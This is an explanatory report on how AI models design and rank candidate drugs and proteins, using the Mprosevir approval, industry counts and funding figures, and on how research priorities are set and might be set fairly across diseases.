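# Governance of AI-driven molecular design: priorities, risk and accountability

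## What AI molecular design does and which decisions follow from it

AI molecular design uses a trained model to propose new small molecules, proteins or genetic sequences with chosen properties. A small molecule is the kind of compound found in a pill, such as aspirin. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a working shape, such as an antibody or an enzyme. Chemists have used computers to search for drugs for decades, but until recently they mostly sorted compounds that already existed or that someone had already thought of. Models can now generate thousands of new structures for medicines, industrial chemicals and enzymes, at very little cost per structure.

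Finding out what a proposed structure does in a living body still takes years and requires laboratories, animals and volunteers. So people have to decide which few proposals to make and test, whether to expose anyone to the resulting compounds, and who pays if one causes harm.

### Predicting, generating and ranking

Most small-molecule drugs work by binding to a pocket on a protein, and they are much easier to design when chemists know the pocket's shape. AlphaFold, a structure prediction model from Google DeepMind, supplies that shape by computing the protein's three-dimensional form from its amino acid sequence. Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) call its accuracy near-experimental in *Generative AI for Biosciences*. Newer tools such as Boltz-2 also estimate how tightly a given small molecule will bind.

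Generators produce new molecular structures. Some treat a protein's sequence as text and learn which sequences are plausible, much as a language model learns which sentences are. Diffusion models, such as the University of Washington's RFdiffusion, start from random noise and remove it step by step until a protein backbone appears, while the user specifies what the protein must do. RFdiffusion's third version, released as open-source software in December 2025, handles every atom of the design and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor, according to Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*. For small molecules, one approach compresses known compounds into a numerical map and generates new molecules from other points on it. Another, SyntheMol, builds each molecule reaction by reaction, so that a chemist has a fair chance of making it. Models such as Evo generate DNA sequences. Any model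 that learns from biological data to predict or generate proteins or genetic sequences is a biological design tool.

Zhang and colleagues put the number of possible small molecules at more than 10^60. Chemists can make only a tiny fraction of these, so ranking matters. A ranking model scores each structure for properties such as binding, solubility and toxicity, and the chemists make only the compounds near the top of the ranking.

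The method is also weakest at ranking. Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark to Bench*, built an agent, meaning a language model that plans steps and runs other programs, and used it to replay nine past projects from GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca. The agent was given one starting compound and four measured relatives, then ran five rounds of proposing and scoring molecules. The team withheld all the compounds the companies had made later. The agent produced valid molecules without difficulty, whether the language model wrote them itself or used a specialised generator. Six of the nine projects reached their target, and they differed from the other three in how accurate the scoring models were on the chemistry in question. In one GSK project, the solubility target lay outside the range of the scoring model's training data, and the attempt failed.

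Nobody synthesised the agent's proposals, so "reached the target" means only that a model predicted they would. The failures are therefore better evidence than the successes. They are consistent with a general problem with scoring models, which learn from compounds already measured and become less reliable as designs become more novel.

### One molecule, from library to sale

Chemists synthesise a proposed drug, test it against the isolated target protein and then in cells, alter it and repeat the process, which is called the design-make-test-analyse cycle. The molecules that do well are then tested in animals. A candidate is a molecule that a team selects for development after laboratory tests. Trials in people come next. Phase 1 is small and mostly about safety, phase 2 is designed to find a first sign of benefit, and phase 3 is the large trial on which a regulator bases pre-market authorisation,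 its permission to sell the drug. A released compound is one that reaches people or the environment in a trial, on the market or through emissions, so a drug becomes one when the first volunteer receives it. Industrial chemicals and enzymes usually reach workers, customers and rivers without any trial in people.

The Chinese COVID-19 drug Mprosevir has gone from discovery to regulatory approval. It blocks the 3CL protease, an enzyme that coronaviruses need to copy themselves. In September 2026 China's medicines regulator, the NMPA, gave it conditional approval for adults with mild to moderate illness. The state newspaper Global Times relayed an account of the discovery from the drug's developers, who are Westlake University in Hangzhou, its associated laboratory and its spin-off company.

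| Step | What did the sorting | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-encoded library | nothing yet | 49 billion compounds |
| Binding test | the viral protein itself | over 100 hits |
| Virtual screening | an AI model, in a matter of days | 9 compounds |
| Activity tests | laboratory assays | 6 active compounds |
| Toxicity and metabolism tests | laboratory assays | 1 lead |

In a DNA-encoded library, every compound carries a strand of DNA as a barcode. Chemists mix the whole library with the target protein, keep whatever binds, and read the barcodes to identify it. This laboratory step cut 49 billion compounds to about a hundred, a reduction of nearly 500 million to one. The AI model then cut the hundred to nine, or about eleven to one, which spared the team from making and testing some ninety more compounds one at a time. But the model chose among molecules that chemists had already built,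 so it did not invent the drug.

AI has an even smaller role in the scientific record. New Drug Approvals' *Iscartrelvir*, an entry in an online drug catalogue, lists Mprosevir's active ingredient under the code WU-04. Hou, Shuai and colleagues (2023) described WU-04 as their lead compound in *Development of Highly Potent Noncovalent Inhibitors of SARS-CoV-2 3CLpro*, more than three years before the approval. They report screening the same library of 49 billion, but they ranked the hits with docking, a calculation of how well a molecule fits a pocket, and name no AI model at that step. They made five compounds, of which four were active. The two sets of numbers may be compatible, since the five all belong to one chemical family and the nine may have included others. These two accounts are not enough to determine exactly what the AI model contributed.

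The next steps were ordinary laboratory work. WU-04 halved the enzyme's activity at 72 nanomolar. Hou and colleagues determined the crystal structure of WU-04 bound to the enzyme, then made seven variants, none of which worked better. Replacing a single nitro group with hydrogen eliminated the effect. In human lung cells, the compound halved viral replication at 12 nanomolar. In infected mice, it performed about as well as the same high dose of nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in Pfizer's Paxlovid.

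The human trials used another code name, WPV01. Phase 1 enrolled 108 healthy adults, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study of WPV01 in Healthy Subjects*, and MedPath's *Mprosevir* lists a phase 2 trial of 80 patients. Phase 3 enrolled 1,350 patients between June and September 2023, according to its entry in the US trial registry, *Phase III Clinical Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of WPV01*. The developers advertise three and a half years from discovery to the end of trials. *Китай одобрил первый в мире ИИ-препарат от COVID-19*, in the Russian trade paper Pharmvestnik, compares that figure with an industry norm of 10 to 15 years, but the norm covers the whole path to market, and Mprosevir's approval took another three years. The fairer figure is six and a half years, of which the AI model's selection took days.

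### Why "AI-designed" has no agreed meaning

Pharmvestnik's headline calls Mprosevir the world's first AI drug against COVID-19, while Global Times calls it "AI-assisted". No rule governs either label. "AI-discovered" is not a regulatory term, as IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) points out, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not record whether a company used AI to find a product. IntuitionLabs is a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, so its tallies deserve some caution, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this point.

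In its strongest sense, the term covers a drug for which AI picked both the protein to attack and the molecule to attack it with. The usual example is rentosertib, a treatment from the Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that it took 18 months to get from choice of target to preclinical candidate, and that a phase 2a trial of 71 patients followed. In April 2026 the Emirates' medicines regulator described another Insilico compound, ISM0387, as "fully AI-discovered and developed", according to the state news agency WAM (2026), although it had been tested only in animals. Insilico's researchers had generated and tested more than 90 molecules in about six months to find it. In the weakest sense, the term covers drugs for which AI helped only with testing. Sanofi, for example,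 credits AI with letting it skip a dose-selection study for its asthma drug lunsekimig, which doesn't establish whether AI designed the molecule.

People who count AI drugs draw the line at different points along this range, which is a good reason to distrust any total given without a definition of "AI drug".

### How far the field has got

The most careful count comes from an academic study, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, which Haque, Sai-Palm and their co-authors presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology in 2026. According to IntuitionLabs, they found 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Sixty of the drugs had completed phase 1, and eight had completed phase 2. A rival tracker, which uses its own definition, counts more than 173 programmes in clinical development.

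The team's figure for March 2026 was 129 drugs at 69 companies, about a tenth more than eight months earlier, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*, a Reuters report of November 2026. Most of the programmes are still at an early stage. In the same report, large companies describe much bigger gains in the laboratory. Novo Nordisk says it now needs about three design cycles of four weeks each, where it used to need eight cycles of eight weeks. If the cycles run end to end, the total falls from 64 weeks to 12. Novartis says the time from the start of a project to a candidate has fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. These are the companies' own figures, with no control group, and firms that have spent heavily on AI have reason to view them favourably. But seven large drugmakers gave Reuters similar accounts, so the gains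 are probably at least partly real.

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), and the first patient in rentosertib's phase 3 trial received a dose only on 9 September. Generate:Biomedicines, an American company, started phase 3 of an AI-engineered asthma antibody in December 2025. In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company, was still aiming to have its first drug in trials by the end of the year, according to The Business Times' *AI's billions and slick pledges heap pressure on pharma veterans*. Money has come in faster than medicines, with deals reaching $46 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*.

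### Testing is the scarce step

If every drug company saved a year of laboratory cycles, as Novo Nordisk did, the path to market would shorten by a tenth at most, since the industry estimates that it takes 10 to 15 years. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials, aim to improve success* reports that the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials and that regulators approve only around 12% of the drugs that enter them. Development times have recently risen back to their longest of the past decade, according to the data company IQVIA (2026). This is weak evidence against AI, since most drugs now finishing trials began before these tools existed, but it does suggest that the main delays are in trials and approval. Haque told Reuters that he expects a sharp rise in AI drugs entering trials within three years, but does not think regulators will approve them any quicker.

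If designing a molecule costs almost nothing but testing one does not, an extra million designs adds almost nothing to the number of medicines, but it changes which molecules get tested. A molecule that nobody tests never becomes a medicine, however good it might have been, so the choice of what to test largely determines which medicines exist.

One serious objection to this conclusion is that laboratories are becoming automated too. Teran describes a collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that rents out robotic laboratories. She reports that such laboratories can automate particular workflows but cannot yet switch between tasks as a human researcher does, and that the gap between computation and physical work remains a significant constraint. She expects that within two to five years, systems will design, test and retrain in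 a continuous loop. That could make laboratory tests cheap, but it would do little for a trial in which patients must take a drug for a year before anyone knows whether it works.

The other objection, a strong one, is that better prediction would yield more medicines from the same trials. If the approval rate rose from 12% to 24%, the same number of trials would yield twice as many. BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up that simulates trials on virtual patients, gave Reuters its forecasts for several large trials before the results came in. It got five of six right, including the failure of a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy, but coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in nine. AI-designed drugs have so far done better than others in phase 1, though PharmaVoice notes that this advantage may not last into phase 2. For now trials remain scarce, and the models that might relieve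 the scarcity are least reliable on the newest chemistry.

### What to make, who may release it, who pays

Because tests are scarce, people have to set priorities, giving one molecule or disease money, laboratory time and trial patients ahead of another. Developing Mprosevir was one such decision. By the time it reached the market, China had already approved another drug against the same enzyme, and Paxlovid had been on sale in the United States since 2021. The choice can be defended because Paxlovid needs a booster, ritonavir, that interferes with many other medicines, and Mprosevir does not. In cells, Mprosevir also stopped the viruses behind SARS and MERS. But the 1,350 trial patients and several years of work might have done more good against a disease with no treatment. Neither the chemistry nor an AI model that ranks molecules for a given target can show whether it was the right target.

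Who may release a compound is a separate decision. For a medicine, a regulator formally makes that decision, but people use design tools and order materials before a regulator sees anything. Anyone can download RFdiffusion3, and methods that design useful proteins can also design harmful ones. Deciding who may release a compound therefore starts with deciding who may use the design tools and who may order the materials.

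Another issue is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. If Mprosevir injured patients ten years from now, they might seek compensation from the company that sold it, the university that discovered it, the developer of the model that picked nine compounds from a hundred, or the state that approved it, and each could blame the others.

Accountability is broader than liability, and it applies even when no one is hurt. It is the duty of a named decision-maker to explain a decision to a body that can question it and impose consequences. A drug company already has this duty for the molecules it brings to a regulator, but much less of one for those it drops. As Singh observes, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug regulation leaves out AI used in early discovery. At that stage, a model can discard ninety compounds in a few days.

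## Finding out where the design effort goes now

The priorities of AI molecular design result from thousands of separate decisions by investors, drug companies, AI laboratories, public funders and the owners of training data, and nobody sets them as a whole. A government or charity that wants to change them should first measure them by tracking where the money goes and which topics scientists study, then comparing both with disease burden, the health that people lose to each disease.

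### Who decides by default

Investors decide which companies can afford to design molecules. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion, the largest private fundraising in the industry's history, according to BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C*. It had already raised $2.1 billion in May. The total is now at least $7.7 billion, yet the company has not declared a pipeline of drugs in development. In its announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) mentions internal programmes in oncology and immunology, but outsiders can learn little more about the diseases it has chosen. Its backers include Temasek of Singapore, MGX of Abu Dhabi and the UK Sovereign AI Fund, so some state money is funding a private company's choice of diseases.

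Drug discovery start-ups have raised $23.2 billion in 2026, according to Dealroom data reported by CNBC and cited in UA.News' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion for AI drug development* (2026). Isomorphic's two rounds make up about 31% of that. Smaller AI companies are not doing nearly as well. AI biotechs accounted for less than a quarter of biotech venture financings in the first half of the year but half of the rounds above $200 million, according to BioCentury's *AI biotechs punched above their weight in 1H26 venture megarounds* (2026), and their median round was smaller than that of other biotechs. Seed money, the first capital a company raises, is scarcer than it was five years ago, an Ernst & Young adviser told BioPharma Dive (2026). Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted in BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026* (2026), says investors still prefer later-stage drugs with less risk. A new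 team with an idea for a neglected disease needs early, high-risk funding, which is the hardest kind to get.

Drug companies influence priorities through what they buy. Ren Feng, co-chief executive of Insilico, says in City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) that buyers of an existing candidate look at its efficacy, its safety and how it differs from rival drugs, and don't care whether AI or people made it. An AI company that hopes to sell its candidates therefore has good reason to work on diseases that large drugmakers already find profitable.

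AI laboratories make less visible choices. When Google DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory published AlphaFold's predictions, they left out viral proteins for safety reasons. They also left out proteins shorter than 15 amino acids or longer than 2,700. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) uses the lower cut-off as a natural experiment and finds that research on short proteins above it grew much faster than research on those below it. The estimate for 2024 ranges from 2 to 200 times, so only its direction is useful, but it suggests that a technical limit on a database can change what biologists study. More such choices are coming, since Anthropic and OpenAI both entered biotechnology in 2026 (Dogum, 2026, *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*).

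Public funders can pay for work that nobody else wants to do. From 2000 to 2017, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran the Protein Structure Initiative, which chose proteins from large families in which nobody had solved a structure. According to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026), fewer than 3% of the chosen proteins led to a published structure, and each structure cost $66,000 to $138,000.

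### Headline values and cash

PYMNTS counts $46 billion in AI drug deals for the first half of 2026, against $43 billion in the whole of 2025. The 2026 figure covers both investment and licensing. An investor pays cash for shares, while a drug company that licenses a molecule usually pays a small sum upfront and promises much more if the molecule passes certain milestones, such as a successful trial or a sales target. The announced value of a licensing deal includes all of those promised payments.

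Most of the $46 billion is probably conditional. J.P. Morgan (2026) counted $16.3 billion of venture funding for the entire biopharmaceutical industry in the same six months. Even if all of it had gone to AI companies, about $30 billion would have to come from elsewhere, most likely from licensing deals. J.P. Morgan describes the year's licensing deals as "milestone-heavy".

Nearly all of a deal's value can be conditional. According to Singh, several partnerships announced in 2025 at $5 billion or more paid only 2% upfront, or about $100 million on a $5 billion deal. City News Service reports that by September 2026 Insilico had signed deals that year worth up to $7.3 billion. Insilico reported revenue of $106.3 million for the first half of the year, about 1.5% of that total, but the comparison is rough because the periods differ and some of the revenue probably came from older deals.

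Totals also vary with the source and the definition it uses. Singh gives just over $15 billion for AI partnerships in 2025, about a third of PYMNTS's figure for investment and licensing together. PitchBook's *药物研发中的人工智能* (2025), a report on AI in drug development, counts $3.2 billion of venture capital in the twelve months to November 2025. For comparison, Lanier's *Biopharma shatters quarterly deal record with $90.4B Q2 haul* (2026) puts all biopharmaceutical deals at $170 billion in the first half of 2026.

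For someone studying priorities, cash is a better guide than announced deal values to what teams can do this year. Announced values still show which diseases buyers would pay for if the science worked. Neither figure is much use without knowing which disease each deal covers, and industry totals combine all diseases.

### Which topics AI users study

Scientists' attention is harder to count than money, but there are now some large studies of it. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers mostly develop AI methods rather than apply them.

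To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained the language model BERT to recognise them from titles and abstracts. They trained it first on papers from eight well-known AI journals and conferences, then on papers from a larger set of AI venues that the first version had helped to identify. Twelve experts, three per paper, labelled a sample of 1,320 papers without seeing the model's classifications. Against their labels the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1, which combines the share of AI papers it found with the share of papers it flagged that did use AI. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

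The individual rewards of using AI are large. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who did not, received 4.84 times more citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Their teams averaged 1.33 fewer members, and most of the reduction was in junior scientists.

To measure the breadth of the research, Hao and colleagues used a second language model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from a field and measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper, repeating this 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers, and the gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers citing the same AI work were also 22% less likely to cite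 one another, which the team interprets as people crowding around popular results without building on each other's work.

In the same analysis, a topic's popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders had almost no relation to how much AI research it attracted, whereas the amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal. If that is right, data availability sets priorities without anyone having decided that it should. A disease with thousands of measured compounds would attract modellers, and one with a few dozen would not, even if a funder had declared it urgent.

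The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much, and AI papers are under 1% of the total. Part of the gap may come from wording, because abstracts that describe neural networks and training data share a vocabulary, which could bring them closer together on the map even when their subjects differ.

The study is also correlational. Scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already have been more productive, better funded or more drawn to topics with plenty of data. Hao and colleagues still found the advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but publication records don't capture every difference between scientists. They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. The most common methods in their sample also include support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical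 techniques much older than today's generative models. The study therefore provides good reason to expect that AI research gathers where data are plentiful, but only weak evidence about how generative models will change the choice of molecules.

### Did AlphaFold move research towards neglected proteins?

AlphaFold allows a cleaner test because biologists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures in July 2021. The predictions added little for proteins whose structures laboratories had already solved, but a great deal for the rest. Hill and Stein compared the two groups across 546,646 catalogued proteins, only 8% of which had a solved structure beforehand. After the release, basic research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35 to 40% in 2024. Papers on unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often, which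 supports the view that AlphaFold caused the shift.

Those percentages start from a low base. Before AlphaFold, solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers per protein as unsolved ones. If a solved protein had ten papers a year and an unsolved one had one, a 25% relative rise for the unsolved protein would narrow the ratio from 10:1 to 8:1.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also found that research had widened. Among 245,396 experimental structures, the share from families of similar proteins that nobody had examined before had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures it predicted with confidence. In a separate set of papers that use structures rather than produce them, research on understudied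 human genes rose by 29% relative to its 2020 level.

Mohnen and Gans come to nearly the opposite conclusion for laboratory experiments. They compared some 530,000 proteins by how much of each AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For a fully covered protein, the number of experimental structures deposited in the public archive rose by 41%, and repeat work on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not rise, and those that did appear tended to be of close relatives of solved proteins. New protein families and unfamiliar shapes became rarer in the archive. Mohnen and Gans warn that AI could deepen knowledge of familiar proteins while leaving later models, which will learn from that archive, short of data about the others.

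These studies are all recent, and neither Hill and Stein's working paper nor Sun and colleagues' preprint has been peer reviewed. They disagree partly because they measure different things. Hill and Stein count papers about proteins, which take little work to write once a predicted structure exists. Mohnen and Gans count laboratory structures, which can take years and cost $100,000 or more. It makes sense that a free prediction would broaden the first kind of work more than the second. But Sun and colleagues also looked at laboratory structures and found widening among confidently predicted proteins, where Mohnen and Gans found narrowing, and this conflict is unresolved. Sun and colleagues compare the trend after 2021 with the trend before it, so anything else that changed around 2021 could affect their result, although they found no such change in papers that did not cite AlphaFold. Innovation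 Growth Lab (2025) also reports more unusual structures in work linked to AlphaFold. Google DeepMind supported that study, but the lab controlled its methods.

Hill and Stein found no detectable shift in early drug discovery in the three years after AlphaFold. They counted published experiments that test whether a small molecule affects a protein. Before AlphaFold, proteins with solved structures had more than 60 times as many of these experiments as proteins without. The estimates are noisy, and the database leaves out tests that companies keep private. Still, their explanation is plausible. A structure shows a chemist where a molecule might bind, but nobody will pay to look for one until someone has shown that the protein matters in a disease. Basic research on how these proteins relate to disease has increased, so drug discovery may follow.

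Whether a tool widens research may depend on where it helps most. In Sun and colleagues' model, scientists pick the project with the best expected payoff, so they shift towards familiar or unfamiliar problems depending on where AI raises the chance of success more. Similarly, in Gans's earlier models, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises, limited AI encourages incremental work, and only sufficiently capable AI makes novel work worthwhile. AlphaFold performs about as well on unsolved proteins as on solved ones, but the models that rank small molecules are least reliable on new chemistry. By this reasoning, those models are more likely than AlphaFold to keep drug designers close to what they already know.

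### What missing data and laboratories do in Africa

Kelly Chibale, a chemist who founded the H3D drug discovery centre at the University of Cape Town, points out in *The Role of AI in Drug Discovery in Africa* (2026) that drug companies hold vast datasets but restrict access to them, while public datasets are smaller and come from mixed sources. Many African countries lack standardised health records and comprehensive biobanks, which store tissue and blood samples for research. Models trained on the available data have therefore learned mostly from other populations.

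Chibale's main example predates AI drug design. In 2015 Zimbabwe adopted the HIV drug efavirenz as a first-line treatment, at a dose that had worked in the United States and Europe. About 20% of Africans carry genetic variants that make them break the drug down slowly, compared with as few as 3% of Europeans and Americans. Many Zimbabwean patients were in effect taking an overdose, and some had serious side effects. A dosing model trained on data from the same American and European patients would have led to the same mistake.

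H3D's own experience is more encouraging. In 2021 the centre had no in-house AI expertise, so it partnered with the Ersilia Open Source Initiative, a group that builds AI tools for drug discovery in poorer countries. Together they developed models that predict whether a compound will be active against malaria or tuberculosis. The models need little computing power, and the centre retrains them every six months on new results from its own laboratory.

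Chibale concludes that AI can help Africa move from receiving medicines to creating them. He runs the centre and has an interest in the idea, but the case supports a narrower version. Cheap models helped H3D because it already had a compound library and a laboratory to test the compounds. A university without either could download the same software but would have no local data to train it on. Such universities lack laboratory measurements, and little money is available to produce them. The Gates Foundation and the charity LifeArc gave $7.2 million in 2023 to start a network that linked 21 research institutions in eight African countries by 2024. Isomorphic's November funding round was nearly 700 times as large.

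### The mismatch ratio

A simple way to compare effort with need is the mismatch ratio:

mismatch ratio = a disease's share of research effort ÷ its share of global disease burden

Effort can mean research spending or the number of AI programmes. The usual measure of burden is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. An effort-to-burden ratio of 1 means effort matches burden, and a ratio of 0.1 means a disease gets a tenth of the effort its burden alone would suggest.

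The same calculation works for a region. Chibale reports that Africa hosted 2.2% of the world's clinical trials between 2012 and 2023 while bearing 20% of the world's disease burden. Africa's ratio is 2.2 ÷ 20, or 0.11. The ratio measures where trials take place, not which diseases they address, and Africans can benefit from drugs tested elsewhere. The efavirenz case shows why location still matters.

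The World Health Organization publishes DALYs by cause, and the G-FINDER survey tracks research funding for neglected diseases, including malaria. G-FINDER does not cover the common cancers, so comparing malaria with one of them requires cancer funding data from another source, which may count spending differently. The comparison does not require global totals, because they cancel out. The two diseases have equal mismatch ratios when research funding per DALY is the same for both.

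By Chibale's figures, malaria killed about 600,000 people in 2023. About 95% of them were in Africa, and about 75% of those, or some 430,000, were children under five. If each child lost about 85 years of life, together they lost roughly 36 million years. An imaginary cancer that also killed 600,000 people a year, at an average age of 75, with each losing about 15 years, would take 9 million years. Malaria would need four times as much research money as the cancer to receive the same amount per year of life lost. Counting malaria's older victims would raise that further, and counting illness before death would add to both totals.

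Counting AI programmes instead of money gives unreliable ratios for single diseases because the numbers are small. A disease with 1% of global burden would have a proportional share of about one of the 117 AI-enabled drugs in Haque and Sai-Palm's count. With no drugs its ratio is 0, with one it is 0.85, and with two it is 1.7, so one company's decision can move a disease from under-served to over-served. Programme counts are more useful for large groups, such as all infectious diseases together.

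Many scientists would object that burden does not measure tractability, the chance that more research will succeed. One disease may do enormous harm while nobody knows which protein to target, and another may need only one good molecule for a cure. Some diseases already have cheap remedies that fail to reach patients, so a new drug may be the wrong thing to fund. This objection is right about how to spend the next dollar, and a funder who pushed every ratio to 1 would waste money.

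But tractability is partly a result of earlier spending. The NIH started a programme in 2014 because drug research had clustered on a small set of proteins. It estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and that approved medicines target only about 15% of these. Hill and Stein attribute much of the clustering to habit rather than scientific promise, since researchers still focus on proteins that were known before the human genome was mapped. A disease can look intractable because few people have worked on it. A low ratio therefore needs explaining, and the cause might be weak science, patients' poverty or missing data. Whoever chooses the targets has to judge how much each of these matters.

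Another objection is that spending does not measure output. Ten companies may spend heavily on the same popular target and produce one medicine between them. AI makes spending an even worse measure, because a team with shorter laboratory cycles may produce more candidates with less money. Its disease would then appear neglected just as work on it sped up.

The remedy is to calculate the ratio separately for spending, candidates, trials and approved medicines. If a disease has a fair share of candidates but few trials, more design software will not help it, and the money should go to trials. If it has a fair share of spending but few candidates, the likely causes are poorly understood biology or too little data, which more spending of the same kind won't fix.

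## Choosing what to design for, and who should choose

A low mismatch ratio cannot show whether a disease should get the next drug project, or who should decide. The design models cannot decide either, at least for now. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people generally give a predictive model its problem, training data and measure of success. He helped build the early robot scientists Adam and Eve and believes that progress towards machines capable of Nobel-quality discoveries is ahead of schedule, but he still thinks people are better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones.

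People must choose what to design for, and scientists, investors, public bodies, and patients with the disease all have a serious claim to make that choice.

### Scientists, investors, public bodies or patients

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) makes the classic case for letting scientists choose their own problems. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, compared research to a jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces into a separate room, almost nothing fits. The helpers do far better around one table, where each can see every piece the others place and notice what it makes possible. A supervisor who told everyone where to work would reduce the group's ability to his own. In science, the helpers are researchers who follow their own judgement, and published results let them see each other's work.

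Polanyi also thought that nobody could foresee the uses of a discovery. On a BBC programme in January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity, which Einstein had published forty years earlier. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. Polanyi wrote that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

Polanyi's account fits drug design badly. He expressly excluded industrial and government laboratories, and a drug project starts from a known purpose. Drug companies also keep most of their measurements private, so chemists at different companies cannot see most of one another's results. And if AI research concentrates where data are plentiful, as Hao and colleagues found, scientists who choose their own problems may neglect whole diseases.

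A defender of Polanyi can answer that planners have done no better. In 1945 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, tried to list neglected subjects for universities to take up. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list, which he found vague and trivial, and he reports that universities hardly noticed the result. He had opposed the exercise from the start, so his account is not impartial. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, recommends keeping his warnings about economic influence on science but softening his conclusions. For molecular design, that would leave scientists in charge of basic biology and of judging whether a project can work, but not of the final decision on which disease comes first.

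Investors follow demand, and the argument for letting them choose is that prices reflect information no committee could collect. Polanyi saw the market as a special case of the way scientists coordinate by adjusting to each other's work, with prices in place of published results. Investors also lose money when they misjudge demand, while committee experts usually lose nothing by backing the wrong disease.

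But demand depends on what people can pay, and a family that would give everything it has for a malaria drug may have only a few dollars. Supporters of the market reply that governments and charities should raise demand by promising to pay for such a drug, and let investors respond. That can work, but someone still has to decide which disease to make the promise for.

Public bodies can count every patient equally, rich or poor. British experience suggests that they also choose different projects. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier comparison of randomised trials that Britain's main non-commercial funders supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the charities mostly responded to researchers' own proposals, and their trials dealt mainly with drugs, cancer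 and heart disease. Health departments mostly chose the topics first and then invited proposals. Their trials covered many kinds of treatment and a much wider range of illnesses.

Officials can still choose badly. They spend other people's money, hear most from organised lobbies, and may know little about which science is ready. The best argument for letting them choose anyway is that a public body can publish its criteria, so outsiders can catch its mistakes, whereas they cannot check an investor's private memo. This argument does not apply to a public body that keeps its reasons secret.

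Patients know which harms they most want to be rid of, and researchers often guess wrong. Crowe and colleagues looked at the first 14 partnerships of the James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative that brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on research priorities. Drugs, vaccines and biological medicines made up 18% of the treatments in their priorities, compared with 37% in non-commercial trials recruiting in Britain over roughly the same period and 86% in commercial ones. This is a reason for caution before commissioning a new molecule. However, the 14 conditions included pressure ulcers and urinary incontinence, and a different selection might have produced more requests for drugs.

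Patients cannot ask for research they have never heard of. In an interview for *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020), one partnership leader said that some basic science questions would never come up in such a group, however important they were. This matters less if patients choose the problem and leave the method to scientists. Researchers have blind spots too. A partnership on asthma asked about breathing exercises, and a randomised trial followed. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group of respiratory researchers, said nobody would have identified how much support the subject had without the partnership.

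No one group should choose alone, because each knows different things. A funder can ask patients what the problem is, public health experts how large it is, scientists whether a molecule could solve it, and companies what it would take to make and sell one. The funder then needs an open way to combine the answers.

### From a need to a ranked list

Suppose a charity has money to design and test one new medicine. It could proceed in seven steps.

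1. Define the need. This means naming the patients, the harm, and what existing treatment fails to do. "Small children with malaria who cannot keep tablets down" is a need, while "a better inhibitor of this enzyme" is already somebody's solution.
2. Write a target product profile, a short document that sets out the properties the finished medicine must have. It covers who will take the medicine and how, how well it must work, which side effects are tolerable, how long it must keep in the heat and what it may cost.
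3. Set the criteria and their weights before anyone scores a project, so that nobody can pick weights to suit a favourite.
4. Score each project on each criterion, and record the evidence and the scorers' names.
5. Publish the ranking with the reasons, including the reasons for the projects that lost.
6. Hear appeals from patients, researchers and rejected applicants, before people who did not do the scoring.
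7. Revise the ranking on a fixed date, or sooner if the facts change, for example because another company's drug wins approval.

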